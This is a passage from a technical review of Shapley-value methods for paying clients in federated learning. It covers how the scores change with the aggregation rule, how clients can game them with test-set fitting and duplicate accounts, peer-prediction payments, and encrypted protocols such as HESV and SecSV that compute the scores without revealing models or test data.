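Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, taken over all the parameters of the model. An update identical to the reference is worth 1. The empty coalition's update is zero, so it is worth 1/2. An update as long as the reference is worth 1/3 if it is at right angles to the reference and 1/5 if it points in the opposite direction. An update in the right direction but twice as long is worth 1/2, the same as the empty coalition's.

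The server needs very little computation for this, because the squared distance expands into dot products, written ⟨x, y⟩:

‖Δ_S − Δ_val‖² = (1/|S|²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨Δᵢ, Δⱼ⟩ − (2/|S|) × Σᵢ ⟨Δᵢ, Δ_val⟩ + ‖Δ_val‖²

The sums run over the members of the coalition S. Ten clients and the reference give 66 different dot products. From these, the server can calculate the worth of any of the 1,024 coalitions with simple arithmetic. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* estimated the Shapley values from 20 random orders per round in its experiments, but with this expansion the server could easily have computed them exactly.

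The experiment used 100 clients with photographs, ten of which took part in each round, and a server with 500 examples. Either 20 or 50 of the clients had systematically wrong labels. The server weighted each client's update by the client's accumulated score and ignored clients whose total was negative. The resulting model was more accurate than models trained with plain averaging, leave-one-out scores or a score based on the direction of the updates. When 20 clients had wrong labels, all 20 ended up with a weight of zero.

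Many honest clients with unusual mixes of classes also received low values, because the utility function rewards updates for resembling the one the server would have learned from its own examples. A hospital with data on a rare disease could easily send a useful update that points in a very different direction. Ignoring that update for a few rounds may do little damage to the model, but if the values determined payments, the hospital would get nothing. The values also add up to the clients' combined similarity to the server's update, rather than to the improvement in accuracy.

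### Valuing clusters of clients

Cheng and colleagues still test models on real examples but treat groups of similar clients as single players. Their method, hierarchical gradient-based Shapley, measures a coalition's worth by how much it reduces the loss on the server's validation examples:

v(S) = L(θ) − L(θ − η × Σ over i in S of pᵢ gᵢ)

Here L is the loss, θ the current model, η the step size, gᵢ client i's gradient (the direction that raises the loss on its data, so the model moves the opposite way) and pᵢ its share of all the data. GTG-Shapley rescales these shares within each coalition, so a single client's update is applied at full weight. This formula leaves the shares unchanged, so one client among a hundred moves the model only slightly.

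The calculation for N clients has four steps:

1. The server shortens each gradient, which may have ten million entries, to a list of 1,024 numbers. Each number is a sum of all the entries multiplied by random weights, and the weights are the same for every client. The squared distance between two short lists is on average the same as between the full gradients, with a typical error of about 4%.
2. It sorts the clients into about √N clusters with similar lists, so 100 clients form ten clusters.
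3. It draws 50 random orders of the clusters. In each order it adds the clusters' gradients one cluster at a time, tests the model after each, and credits the cluster with the fall in loss. The average over the orders is the cluster's value, Φ.
4. It divides each cluster's value among its members by how well their gradients match g_val, the gradient on the server's own examples.

For the last step, let sᵢ be the dot product of gᵢ and g_val. Members with sᵢ of zero or less get nothing, and the others get

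φᵢ = Φ × exp(sᵢ / (τ‖g_val‖)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / (τ‖g_val‖))

where the sum runs over the members with positive scores and τ is 0.05. If no member of a cluster has a positive score, the server redistributes the cluster's value among the other clusters.

The division within a cluster is very unequal. If g_val has length 1 and two members score 0.50 and 0.25, the ratio of their payments is e⁵, or about 148, so they get 99.3% and 0.7% of the cluster's value. Cheng and colleagues want this effect because it rewards clients with rare, valuable data. But the Shapley value would not normally divide the money this way, and if two hospitals had fairly similar data, one could get almost all the money. If a cluster's value is negative, the formula gives most of the loss to the cluster's best-matching member.

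The number of tests grows as the square root of the number of clients. The table gives the rank correlation with the round's Shapley values calculated more thoroughly, using every coalition for 16 clients and 10,000 random orders for the larger groups.

| Data | Clients | Tests per round | Hierarchical method | GTG-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16 | 200 | 0.985 | 0.810 |
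| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 100 | 500 | 0.965 | 0.782 |
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 500 | 1,100 | 0.952 | 0.795 |
| Text (Stack Overflow) | 1,000 | 1,550 | 0.941 | not tested |

The sampling is unnecessary for 16 clients, because four clusters have only 16 coalitions and the server could test them all. GTG-Shapley's results are also hard to interpret, because Cheng and colleagues describe it as comparing clients' gradients in pairs. Liu and colleagues' algorithm does not do this, so Cheng and colleagues may have tested a different method.

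They report that valuing 100 simulated hospitals took 14.2 seconds a round, against more than five hours with 10,000 random orders. Most of this gain comes from drawing 200 times fewer orders, and the clusters account for about a factor of ten. The 14.2 seconds is itself doubtful. The server held 10% of the data for validation, about 22,000 X-rays, so running 500 tests on all of them would take 11 million predictions, or some 790,000 a second on one graphics processor. Their kind of network cannot run that fast at normal image sizes. They probably used a much smaller sample for each test, which would make the scores noisier.

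Cheng and colleagues calculate that 14 orders would be enough and that 50 is well above what is needed. But they allow an error of 0.05 in marginal contributions that span a range of only 0.1. By the same formula, limiting the error to 0.01 would take about 356 orders. The high correlations suggest that the estimates are much better than this worst case, at least when clients differ a lot.

When all clients have the same mix of data, the clusters are arbitrary and the rank correlation falls to 0.45. This matters less than it seems, since such clients deserve nearly equal payments and their ranking is mostly noise. Cheng and colleagues recommend equal shares in that case, and suggest identifying it by checking how the labels are distributed across clients. That check would give the server still more information about each client.

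### What each method needs

The table compares the methods for a single round. For GTG-Shapley the number of tests is the estimate from the timings above.

| Method | Models tested per round | What the server must see | Most clients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-Shapley | About 70–100 for 10 clients | Every update, a test set | 10, and 8 real hospitals |
| DPVS-Shapley | All 32 coalitions for 5 clients, on fewer examples | Every update, a test set | 5 |
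| Owen sampling | 40 for 10 clients | Every update, a test set | 100, with 10 per round |
| Trajectory Shapley value | None, but one extra training run | Every update, labelled examples to train on | 100, with 10 per round |
| Hierarchical gradient-based Shapley | 500 for 100 clients | Every update, a validation set | 1,000 |

All of these methods need every client's update, but Cheng and colleagues report that an attack for reconstructing training images from gradients works far worse on their shortened lists than on the full gradients. This protects the hospitals only against someone who sees nothing but the lists, and not against the server, which makes the lists and needs the full gradients to build the models it tests.

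## Scores that change with the method or can be manipulated

Most of the experiments so far averaged the clients' updates. Servers also use other rules for combining updates, for example to speed up training or to limit the damage from one bad update, and the choice of rule changes the model that each coalition would produce. In *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, Geimer, Fiz and State (2024) tested how much the payments depend on the rule by comparing the Shapley values that different rules gave for the same clients and data.

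### Eight ways to combine the same updates

Three clients split the data from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (photographs), and five split MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures). The clients held different amounts of data with a similar mix of classes. Four of the eight aggregation rules were the usual average weighted by data size (FedAvg), the median, a trimmed mean that drops extreme values, and Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The other four, including FedAdagrad and FedYogi, change the size of the server's steps or add momentum. With three levels of inequality in data size, three amounts of local training and 70 random repetitions, the experiments required more than 20,000 training runs.

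The scores were round-based Shapley values, weighted toward early rounds and rescaled into shares of the total reward. Geimer and colleagues first compared them with each client's share of the data. The table gives the largest gap between any client's score and its data share, in percentage points, averaged over runs with very unequal clients.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
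|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 12.6 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Median | 12.8 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| FedAdagrad | 20.7 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| FedYogi | 10.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 16.5 |
| Krum | 35.8 | 51.0 | 16.2 | 17.7 |

When clients held very unequal amounts of data, most rules came much closer to the data shares than equal pay did. When the amounts were nearly equal, equal pay came closer than every rule. But a client with 60% of the data need not deserve 60% of the money, since extra data bring diminishing returns. The rules' measured distances from the data shares may also be too small, because the study chose how many rounds to count by minimising them.

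Comparing the rules with one another does not require deciding what the true shares are. With three clients, one client's share sometimes differed between two rules by as much as 50 percentage points of the total reward. If three hospitals were dividing $300,000, a change of rule could therefore raise or lower one hospital's payment by $150,000. Even when one of the two rules was the weighted average, the difference reached 30 points, or $90,000. Smaller differences were more common, but differences this large occurred whether the clients had similar or very different amounts of data.

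The server's rule is part of what determines a coalition's worth, so Geimer and colleagues aren't quite right that contributions have no reason to change if only the rule changes. If Krum discards a hospital's update, that update added nothing to the model. Krum scores an update by its nearest neighbours, which a coalition of one or two doesn't have, and this probably explains some of its poor results. Still, the hospital did the same work with the same data under every rule, and would have good reason to argue for whichever one pays it most. The study doesn't report how much the shares change when the same rule runs twice on the same data, so some of the differences between rules may be chance.

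Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) found much smaller changes in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. They divided CIFAR-10 among five clients and averaged the clients' GTG-Shapley scores over ten runs. Their rules included FedProx, which keeps each client's model close to the shared one during local training, and FedNova, which corrects for clients doing different amounts of training.

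| Client | Share of data | FedAvg | FedProx | FedNova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 20.1% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| 2 | 51.1% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 19.8% | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 10.3% | 21.9% | 19.1% | 22.3% |

No client's share moved by more than 3.2 points, but the scores were stable mainly because they were all close to 20%. In another test, Pejo and colleagues gave the clients equally good images but replaced a larger share of labels at random for each successive client, from none for client 1 to all for client 5. With the weighted average, client 1 got 20.3% and client 5 got 18.9%. Client 4, with three quarters of its labels replaced, got the most. A simpler score, based on how closely each update's direction matches that of the combined update, ranked the five clients correctly.

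### What counts as a better model

All these scores used accuracy or loss as the utility function. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* asks whether the clients who raise accuracy also improve the model in other ways. It scores each client four times, with a different utility function each time:

- Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right.
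- Fairness is high when the model gives a particular answer equally often for a protected group and for everyone else.
- Reliability is the share of predictions that stay the same after adding random noise to the input.
- Resilience is the share of correct predictions that survive small changes designed to fool the model.

The experiments used census records, photographs and film reviews, with 4 or 20 clients whose data were either similar or different. For each setting, the paper calculates the rank correlation between the clients' GTG-Shapley scores for accuracy and their scores for each of the other qualities. With 20 clients, all 16 correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. The paper describes its results as below 0.1 with a few exceptions, but with four clients, 11 of the 16 correlations were outside that range. The strongest were for photographs when the clients had different data, at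 −0.32 for reliability and −0.39 for resilience. In that setting, clients who raised accuracy tended to make the model easier to fool. The corresponding correlations for film reviews were 0.31 and 0.24.

A correlation near zero can mean that the qualities are unrelated or that the scores are noisy. The paper notes that most of its scores vary a lot between runs, and it doesn't check how well accuracy rankings from two separate runs agree. The reliability and resilience scores do carry some information, because they correlated above 0.5 with each other.

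A hospital whose data make the model work equally well for men and women could earn little if the group pays for accuracy alone. Since the Shapley value is additive, the hospitals could compute separate scores for accuracy and fairness and split the budget between them, say 70% to 30%. But they have to choose those weights themselves, and each hospital will prefer weights that favor its own data.

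### Paying for a random sample

Payments can also change when the data change. A hospital may hold a million records but release only a random 500 at a time, to protect patients or to comply with a licence. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) treats the Shapley value in this case as a random quantity and estimates its average and variance.

In a small example, three participants supply samples twice. Their estimated Shapley values are 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5 for the first samples, and 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 for the second. Participant 3 would get half of the total the first time and less than a third the second time. The averages are 2.25, 2.75 and 3.5, and the estimated variances are 0.125, 1.125 and 2, so participant 1's value is far more certain than participant 3's. Each estimate uses only two random orders of arrival, so part of this variation is calculation error.

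Repeating the calculation with fresh samples uses up the records that the hospitals are willing to release. Jia and Pei instead draw one larger pool from each participant and resample from it. They tested this on wine data split among ten participants, with a limit of 2,500 records. The limit allowed four repetitions with fresh samples and 200 with the pools. With the pools, the variance of the estimated averages between experiments was 87–96% lower. However, the pools contained 2,477 of the 3,429 available records, so any two sets of pools were bound to be similar, which explains some of the drop in variance.

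In another test, the correct Shapley values were known. Each participant's true average was between about −3 and 3, and a coalition was worth the sum of its members' sample averages. The estimated Shapley values were off by 0.02 to 0.03 on average. Pooling barely changed that error, but it reduced the error in the estimated variance by about 70%. Pooling therefore gives an organiser a better idea of how uncertain a payment is without making the payment more accurate. This was the easiest possible case, because no participant's data overlapped with anyone else's.

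### Are rankings steadier than amounts?

Even if the amounts change with the method, the order of the participants may be more reliable. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found that round-based and retrained Shapley values ranked nine clients almost identically. But they used the same combination rule and utility function for both, so the comparison did not test whether changing either would alter the ranking.

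In Pejo and colleagues' test with five clients, by contrast, the amounts hardly changed but the order changed substantially. Client 2, who held half of the data, came last with FedAvg and first with FedProx. The rank correlation, calculated from the averages in the table, is −0.8 between FedAvg and FedProx, 0.3 between FedAvg and FedNova, and 0.2 between FedProx and FedNova. The scores typically varied by two or three points from run to run, so these rankings are mostly noise.

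The ranking of clients also changes a lot with the utility function, as the correlations for fairness, reliability and resilience show. Geimer and colleagues don't report rankings, and a ranking can stay the same even when a share changes by 50 points. For example, a client whose share falls from 90% to 40% still ranks first if the other two get 30% each. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* makes the same point with scores of 1, 2 and 3, which rank three clients in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 100.

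The reply therefore holds only when clients differ a lot and the organiser has already fixed the rule and the utility function. The ranking is then useful for finding bad clients or choosing participants, but it doesn't determine how much to pay. Paying by rank would make matters worse for similar clients, because it would turn a one-point difference into a large difference in pay.

### Raising a score without better data

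If the score depends on a test set, a client who knows the test examples can shape its update to do well on them. Pejo and colleagues tested this attack with five clients and census records. Over several rounds, the attacker's GTG-Shapley score more than tripled when the clients had similar data and rose by 39% when they had different data. The attacker needed the whole test set and the other clients' individual updates, which a client would normally get only by running the server or intercepting its traffic.

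The attack also lowered the shared model's loss, and Pejo and colleagues conclude that the attacker deserves the higher score. It does only if the improvement carries over to new cases. A hospital that trains on the test X-rays may improve the test result without helping any future patient, and the others would then share their budget with it and get no benefit.

A client could also try to lower a rival's score using only 1–3% of the test set, but this reduced the attacker's own score by more than the rival's. Repeating it damaged the model so badly that a server monitoring the loss would detect the attack. When clients compute their own scores, they can report false ones, a risk that *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) identifies for leave-one-out scores under secure aggregation.

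The four axioms don't prevent any of this, because they take the worth of each coalition as given. An update fitted to the test set raises v(S), so its sender is not a null player, and the efficiency axiom requires the group to pay out the apparent gain.

### Paying for copies

Participants can also earn more by joining twice. Suppose two hospitals have identical records, so the Shapley value pays each half. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) points out that if one enters its data again under another name, its share rises to two thirds and the other's falls to one third, although the model is no better.

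Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that copying yourself once never lowers your total Shapley pay if returns diminish and a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original. In their example with three participants, one participant adds 3 when joining first, 2 on average when joining second and 1 when joining last. Each position is equally likely, so the payment is 2. After copying, the participant gets credit for whichever account joins first. The chances that zero, one or both of the others have already joined become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the payment rises to 7/3. As the number of copies grows, the payment approaches 3, the value of the participant's data alone.

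*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same effect in an experiment. One party had images of the digits 0 and 8, and the other had 2 and 8. As the second party added copies of itself, up to four, its combined Shapley value kept rising and the honest party's kept falling.

The null-player axiom doesn't rule out paying for a copied dataset, because the copy is useful to any coalition without the original. Symmetry requires the organiser to pay as much for the copy as for the original. Efficiency fixes the total payment, so the extra money comes from the other participants.

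The Banzhaf value, a related rule, gives every coalition the same weight, rather than every coalition size as the Shapley value does. Han and colleagues prove that one copy leaves a participant's total Banzhaf value unchanged. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) reports that it is also the most robust rule of its family when performance scores are noisy. But Banzhaf values don't generally add up to v(N), and rescaling them to a fixed budget removes this protection against copying. With two identical hospitals worth 1 together, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. If hospital A adds a copy, its two accounts get 1/4 each and hospital B gets 1/4. Scaled up to the full budget, A's share is again two thirds. To prevent this, the organiser has to keep the undistributed quarter.

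The survey also describes a way of valuing data by their diversity, which copies don't increase. This method requires access to the data, which the hospitals formed the federation to avoid sharing. Checking the identities of ten hospitals is easier than checking those of thousands of phone users.

### Paying for agreement

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, pay clients without measuring the model's performance at all. Their method comes from peer prediction, a field that studies how to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Clients answer many small questions, and the server compares the answers of pairs of clients. For each question k that both have answered, a client gets

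payment = [1 if the two answers to k match] − [1 if the client's answer to another question p matches the peer's answer to a different question q]

The questions can be unlabelled examples that all the clients classify. If there are no shared examples, each model parameter is a question, and the answer is whether the client's update raises or lowers it.

The deduction removes the reward for matching by luck. Suppose half of the X-rays show a disease, and two hospitals each classify 90% of them correctly. They agree on 82% of the X-rays, and their answers to different X-rays match half of the time, so each earns 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32 per question. A hospital that guesses, or always answers "healthy", matches the other half of the time on both the same X-ray and different ones, so it earns nothing. One that reverses its answers earns 0.18 − 0.5 = −0.32. An older version of the method, correlated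 agreement, first estimates from all the reports which answers tend to occur together. It can give full payment to a hospital that reverses its answers, because reversed answers are just as predictable as honest ones.

Witt and colleagues prove that honest reporting earns the most if honest clients give the same answer more often than chance would predict and any two different answers occur together less often than chance. Two diseases that hospitals regularly confuse could violate the second condition. The result also requires that fewer than half of the clients collude. In the X-ray example, if a share λ of the other hospitals reverse their answers, the honest payment becomes (1 − 2λ) × 0.32, which is 0.128 at 30% and zero at 50%. The proof also assumes that a client who makes no effort knows nothing useful. In practice, every client receives the shared model in each round, so a lazy one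 could resend the direction of the last change, which may well agree with the honest updates more often than chance.

In an experiment with ten clients and handwritten digits, the new method came closer on average to exact Shapley values than correlated agreement did, and took far less computing. In most settings, though, each client drew 10,840 images from a pool of about 12,000 shared with one other client, so the two held mostly the same images. This makes agreement between clients more likely than it would be among real hospitals.

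The other tests had no Shapley values to compare the method's scores with. In one, five clients trained a model on 672 photographs of circuit boards to detect missing components, and the method gave one client with poor data a lower reward than the rest. In another, clients adapted large language models to general, financial, medical and coding tasks. Clients that sent honest updates earned the most, free riders earned about zero, and reversed updates had strongly negative scores.

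This approach needs no test set, so there is none to leak or overfit. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of clients if each is compared with a fixed number of peers. Unlike the Shapley value, it also comes with a proof about honesty.

In return, the payments don't add up to the value of the model or measure how much anyone improved it. A hospital that is the only one to see a certain disease would have no other hospital to agree with. Witt and colleagues acknowledge that if one client trains only on class A and another only on class B, the reward falls to zero. With a very uneven mix of digits, honest clients still earned a positive reward of only 0.039.

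Duplicate accounts gain even more under this method than under the Shapley value. Two accounts with the same model always agree, so each earns 0.5 per question from the other, compared with 0.32 from an honest peer. If each of ten hospitals compares answers with all the others and one of them opens a second account, its total payment rises from 0.32 to 0.68. Whoever makes the comparisons must also see each client's answers, and if there are no shared examples, those answers reveal the sign of every entry in the client's update.

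## Computing Shapley values on encrypted models and test data

The methods for computing Shapley values in federated learning have so far needed a server that can read each client's model updates and check predictions against labeled test data. Hospitals may refuse to share either, because updates can reveal patients in the training data and the test examples are patient records. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2023) describes a way to compute the values without showing any server the models or the test data.

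Zheng and colleagues consider a few hospitals that train a diagnostic model together and each contribute some labelled test cases. The worth of a coalition is the accuracy of its combined model on all the test cases. Zheng and colleagues use the federated Shapley value, which requires no extra training, but with five hospitals someone still has to test 31 models in every round. The hospitals encrypt their models before uploading them, and the server can average them without decrypting, so it already has all 31 in encrypted form. Everyone knows the structure of the model, such as the number of layers, but only the hospitals can read the weights.

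The hospitals can't download each coalition's model and test it themselves, because they could subtract one model from another to find a single hospital's update.

### One server, with everything encrypted

A neural network alternates between two kinds of steps. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by the weights and adds up the results, which homomorphic encryption can do. An activation function then changes each result separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero, and this is hard to do on encrypted numbers. In Zheng and colleagues' one-server protocol, HESV, the server therefore computes the linear layers and the clients compute the activations:

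1. One client generates an encryption key and a decryption key and gives both to the other clients, but not to the server.
2. Each client encrypts its models and test cases and uploads them.
3. For each coalition in each round, the server averages the members' encrypted models.
4. The server applies the first layer's encrypted weights to the encrypted test cases and sends the encrypted output to a client.
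5. That client decrypts the output, applies the activation function, encrypts the result and sends it back as the input to the next layer.
6. The server and the clients repeat steps 4 and 5 for each further layer. After the last layer, the client picks the class with the highest score for each test case and encrypts these predictions.
7. The server subtracts the encrypted predictions from the encrypted correct labels. Another client decrypts the differences and reports how many are zero, allowing for the slight noise that the encryption adds.

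The server now has the accuracy of each coalition's model and calculates the Shapley values with ordinary arithmetic. In step 5, the client that decrypts a layer's output must not be the one that supplied its input, because a client that has both could solve for the weights.

HESV is slow partly because step 4 multiplies two encrypted numbers, or ciphertexts. In CKKS, a common type of homomorphic encryption, a ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁), and decrypting it with the secret key s gives c₀ + c₁s. To multiply it by an unencrypted number p, the server only has to compute pc₀ and pc₁. The product of two ciphertexts is

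(c₀ + c₁s) × (d₀ + d₁s) = c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)s + c₁d₁s²

This takes four multiplications and produces a third part, which is multiplied by s². The server then has to turn the three parts back into a pair without knowing s, which usually takes much longer than the multiplications.

One ciphertext can hold many numbers (2,048 in Zheng and colleagues' setup), and the server can multiply two ciphertexts entry by entry in one operation. But the weights and test cases have to line up, and the server has to rotate entries within ciphertexts to add up the right ones, which is also slow. In HESV, a batch can contain at most 45 test cases. They must all come from the same client because each client encrypts its cases separately.

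### Two servers, with the test cases split between them

SecSV, Zheng and colleagues' faster protocol, adds an auxiliary server. Both servers get the encrypted models, and the clients secret-share every number in their test cases between the two servers instead of encrypting it.

Suppose a test case contains the number 37, which the client splits into 81 and 56, as in the earlier example of secret sharing. Each server multiplies the encrypted weight by its own part. If the weight is 2, the products are 162 and 112, still encrypted. The main server adds them, and a client decrypts the sum, 274. Dropping the hundreds gives 74, which is 2 × 37. Neither server has seen the weight or the 37, or multiplied two ciphertexts.

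The client then applies the activation function and splits the results into new parts for the next layer. After the last layer, it splits its predictions the same way. Each server subtracts its part of the correct labels from its part of the predictions. The auxiliary server sends its result to the main server, which adds the two results to determine which cases the model got right.

Because the servers hold the test cases in unencrypted parts, they can rearrange them freely and combine cases from different clients into one batch. Zheng and colleagues designed a matrix multiplication method that uses this. Each output of a linear layer is a sum with one product for every input. Their method arranges the weights and test cases so that one multiplication computes one of these products for every output of every case in the batch. A layer with 48 inputs and two outputs then takes 48 multiplications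 and no rotations for a batch of up to 1,024 cases. In their measurements of a layer this size, the method took about an eleventh as much computing time per case as HESV's method when only the weights were encrypted.

Splitting the models between the servers as well would avoid encryption altogether. The servers would then have to multiply two split numbers x and y, which they can do with the help of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all split between them in advance. The servers reveal only the differences a − x and b − y, which look random, and use

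xy = c − (a − x)b − (b − y)a + (a − x)(b − y)

For example, if x = 3, y = 5, a = 7 and b = 2, then xy = ab + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = 14 − 8 + 21 − 12 = 15. Every multiplication needs new random numbers, and preparing them took 121,393 of the 158,407 seconds when Zheng and colleagues tested this design on a small image network. On a recurrent network, which applies many layers in sequence, rounding errors built up until the scores were useless.

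### Skipping test cases

SecSV also reduces the number of test cases. If the models of two coalitions with no members in common both get a case right, the servers assume the combined coalition's model does too, and skip the case. This method, SampleSkip, resembles DPVS-Shapley, which leaves out examples that a trained model consistently gets right.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the rule with three clients and four test cases, a, b, c and d. Client 1's model and the joint model of clients 2 and 3 both get a and b right. Client 2's model and the joint model of clients 1 and 3 both get b and c right. Client 3's model and the joint model of clients 1 and 2 both get c and d right. The table shows the rule applied to every coalition, starting with the smallest.

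| Coalition | Skipped | Tested | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a, b, c, d | a, b |
| 2 | none | a, b, c, d | b, c |
| 3 | none | a, b, c, d | c, d |
| 1 and 2 | b | a, c, d | b, c, d |
| 1 and 3 | none | a, b, c, d | b, c |
| 2 and 3 | c | a, b, d | a, b, c |
| 1, 2 and 3 | a, b, c, d | none | a, b, c, d |

The servers make 22 predictions instead of 28, and they don't need to test the full coalition's model. They count it as correct on all four cases, although no smaller coalition's model got more than three right.

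Zheng and colleagues prove that the rule is always correct for linear classifiers, which calculate a score for each class directly from the inputs and pick the highest. Suppose one model scores the correct class 3 and the other class 1, and a second model scores them 2 and 1.5. Averaging the two models gives scores of 2.5 and 1.25, so the correct class still has the higher score, as it would with any weighted average.

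With more layers, averaging two models no longer averages their scores. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if the weights are 1 and 1, or −1 and −1. The average of these two networks has weights of 0 and 0 and always returns 0. Models in federated learning are usually much more alike than this, because all the clients in a round start from the same shared model.

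Let Δv_max be the largest share of test cases that the servers wrongly skip for any coalition. Wrongly skipping cases can only overstate a coalition's accuracy, by at most Δv_max, so the difference between two coalitions is also off by at most Δv_max. A client's value for one round is an average of such differences, so its error has the same limit. After T rounds, the error in the client's score is at most T × Δv_max. If the servers wrongly skip up to 0.5% of cases in each of ten rounds, a score could be off by up to 5 percentage points of accuracy. This would be a large error when five clients share an improvement of 80 points, but Zheng and colleagues expect the actual error to be much smaller. The clients can estimate Δv_max on a small test set.

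### The cost of encrypted testing

Zheng and colleagues tested the protocols on a 16-core workstation with five clients and ten rounds of training, which makes 310 models. The clients had different mixes of classes. The four tasks were sorting news articles, predicting which bank customers would open a deposit account, recognising handwritten digits, and predicting which messenger RNAs a microRNA (a short regulatory molecule) acts on. The first two tasks used linear classifiers, the third a small image network, and the fourth a recurrent network. The table gives total running times. The error is the distance between the five clients' scores and the exact ones, in percentage points of accuracy.

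| Task | No protection | HESV | SecSV | SecSV with SampleSkip | Error with SampleSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 2.6 min | 73 min | 18 min | 10 min | 0.10 |
| Bank customers | 3.6 min | 49 min | 2.3 min | 1.3 min | 0.09 |
| Handwritten digits | 17 min | 76 h | 11 h | 3.0 h | 0.64 |
| RNA pairs | 2.4 h | 114 h | 21 h | 9.7 h | 1.82 |

On the digits task, HESV took 274,470 seconds. SecSV took 39,310 seconds, about 40 times as long as the unprotected calculation. With SampleSkip, SecSV was 25.8 times as fast as HESV on this task and between 7.2 and 36.6 times as fast across the four tasks.

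SampleSkip added no measurable error for the linear classifiers, as expected from the theorem. It raised the error from 0.09 to 0.64 points for the digits and from 1.70 to 1.82 points for the RNA pairs, where most of the error comes from the encryption and the splitting. It can also slow SecSV down when the test set is small and the model is simple, because the servers have to prepare a new batch for every coalition.

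Zheng and colleagues attribute SecSV's advantage to avoiding multiplications between ciphertexts. For the digits, though, most of the time saved was in encryption, which dropped from 87,610 seconds to 11 because the clients no longer have to encrypt their results after every activation. The time spent on arithmetic fell from 76,384 seconds to 32,468.

The comparison with the unprotected calculation probably understates how much encryption slows the work. The unprotected program took about 990 seconds to make 3.1 million predictions for the digits, or roughly 3,100 a second, with a network of only about 17,000 weights. An ordinary computer can do this far faster. On the bank data, SecSV took less time than the unprotected program, which also suggests that the unprotected program was slow. Zheng and colleagues note that the slowdown would be larger if the unprotected program ran on graphics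 processors.

Encrypting the models and test data doesn't reduce the number of coalitions, which doubles with each new client. At the speeds measured on the digit data, ten hospitals would need about 15 days with SecSV, or four with SampleSkip. Giving each of the ten training rounds its own processor core would cut these times about tenfold. But twenty hospitals would need about a thousand times as much computing as ten, and real X-ray models often have millions of weights.

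The usual sampling methods don't help such small groups. In the digit experiment, drawing random orders of arrival saved no time, because the orders covered nearly every coalition anyway, and it raised the error from 0.09 to 2.69 points. For larger groups, Zheng and colleagues say their techniques also work with GTG-Shapley. If GTG-Shapley needed 70 to 100 tests per round for ten clients, as Liu and colleagues' timings suggest, SecSV would take 25 to 35 hours with it instead of 15 days, even without SampleSkip.

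### Who has to behave

Zheng and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol and that nobody colludes. They consider this reasonable for organisations that obey the law, and for servers that belong to two cloud companies with reputations to protect. The assumption matters because every client has the same decryption key, so a server that colluded with a single hospital could read every hospital's model and, in HESV, the test cases. In SecSV, the two servers could reconstruct the test cases by combining their parts.

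The protocols also need at least four clients. Suppose the servers are testing hospital 1's model on hospital 2's cases. Hospital 1 must not decrypt anything, because it knows the weights and could work back to the test cases. Hospital 2 knows the inputs, so hospital 3 decrypts the first layer's output instead. Hospital 3 then supplies the input to the next layer, so hospital 4 decrypts that layer's output, and the two take turns from there. Stopping a client from solving for the weights of several layers at once requires two more clients than the model has layers, but Zheng and colleagues consider this attack unlikely because it would take a large number of deliberately chosen inputs.

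These rules are hard to satisfy for the model that combines all the updates, because every hospital receives it for the next round. Whoever decrypts the first layer's output therefore knows the weights too. In the digit network, they would have 256 equations for the 784 pixels of each image, which is too few to recover the image exactly but may be enough to make it recognizable. The hospitals could avoid the problem by running this one model on their own cases without encryption and reporting how many it got right.

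The main server in SecSV learns slightly more than which cases a model gets right, although Zheng and colleagues describe the servers as learning only that. It subtracts the correct label from the predicted one before it checks whether the difference is zero. If 1 means ill and 0 means healthy, a difference of −1 can only come from an ill patient whom the model called healthy. The server therefore learns the diagnosis of every test patient whom any coalition's model gets wrong, though not who the patient is.

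Hidden test data also make it easier to cheat. A hospital could upload thousands of test cases that closely resemble its own training patients. Since the utility function pools all the cases, this would raise the hospital's score, and nobody else could inspect the cases. The hospitals could limit the effect by giving each hospital's test set the same weight.

Even if every party follows the rules, the protocols don't hide the scores or the accuracy of each coalition's model from the server. Zheng and colleagues say no protocol of this kind can prevent all leaks, because the scores reveal information about the private models and test data.

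### Later protocols

In 2026, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues could still name only a few attempts to score clients privately, and they objected to the encrypted multi-server approach because it takes so much computation. Most newer protocols reduce the computation by calculating something simpler than the Shapley value of a federated neural network. These protocols come mainly from research on data markets, where buyers want to know what sellers' data are worth before paying for them.

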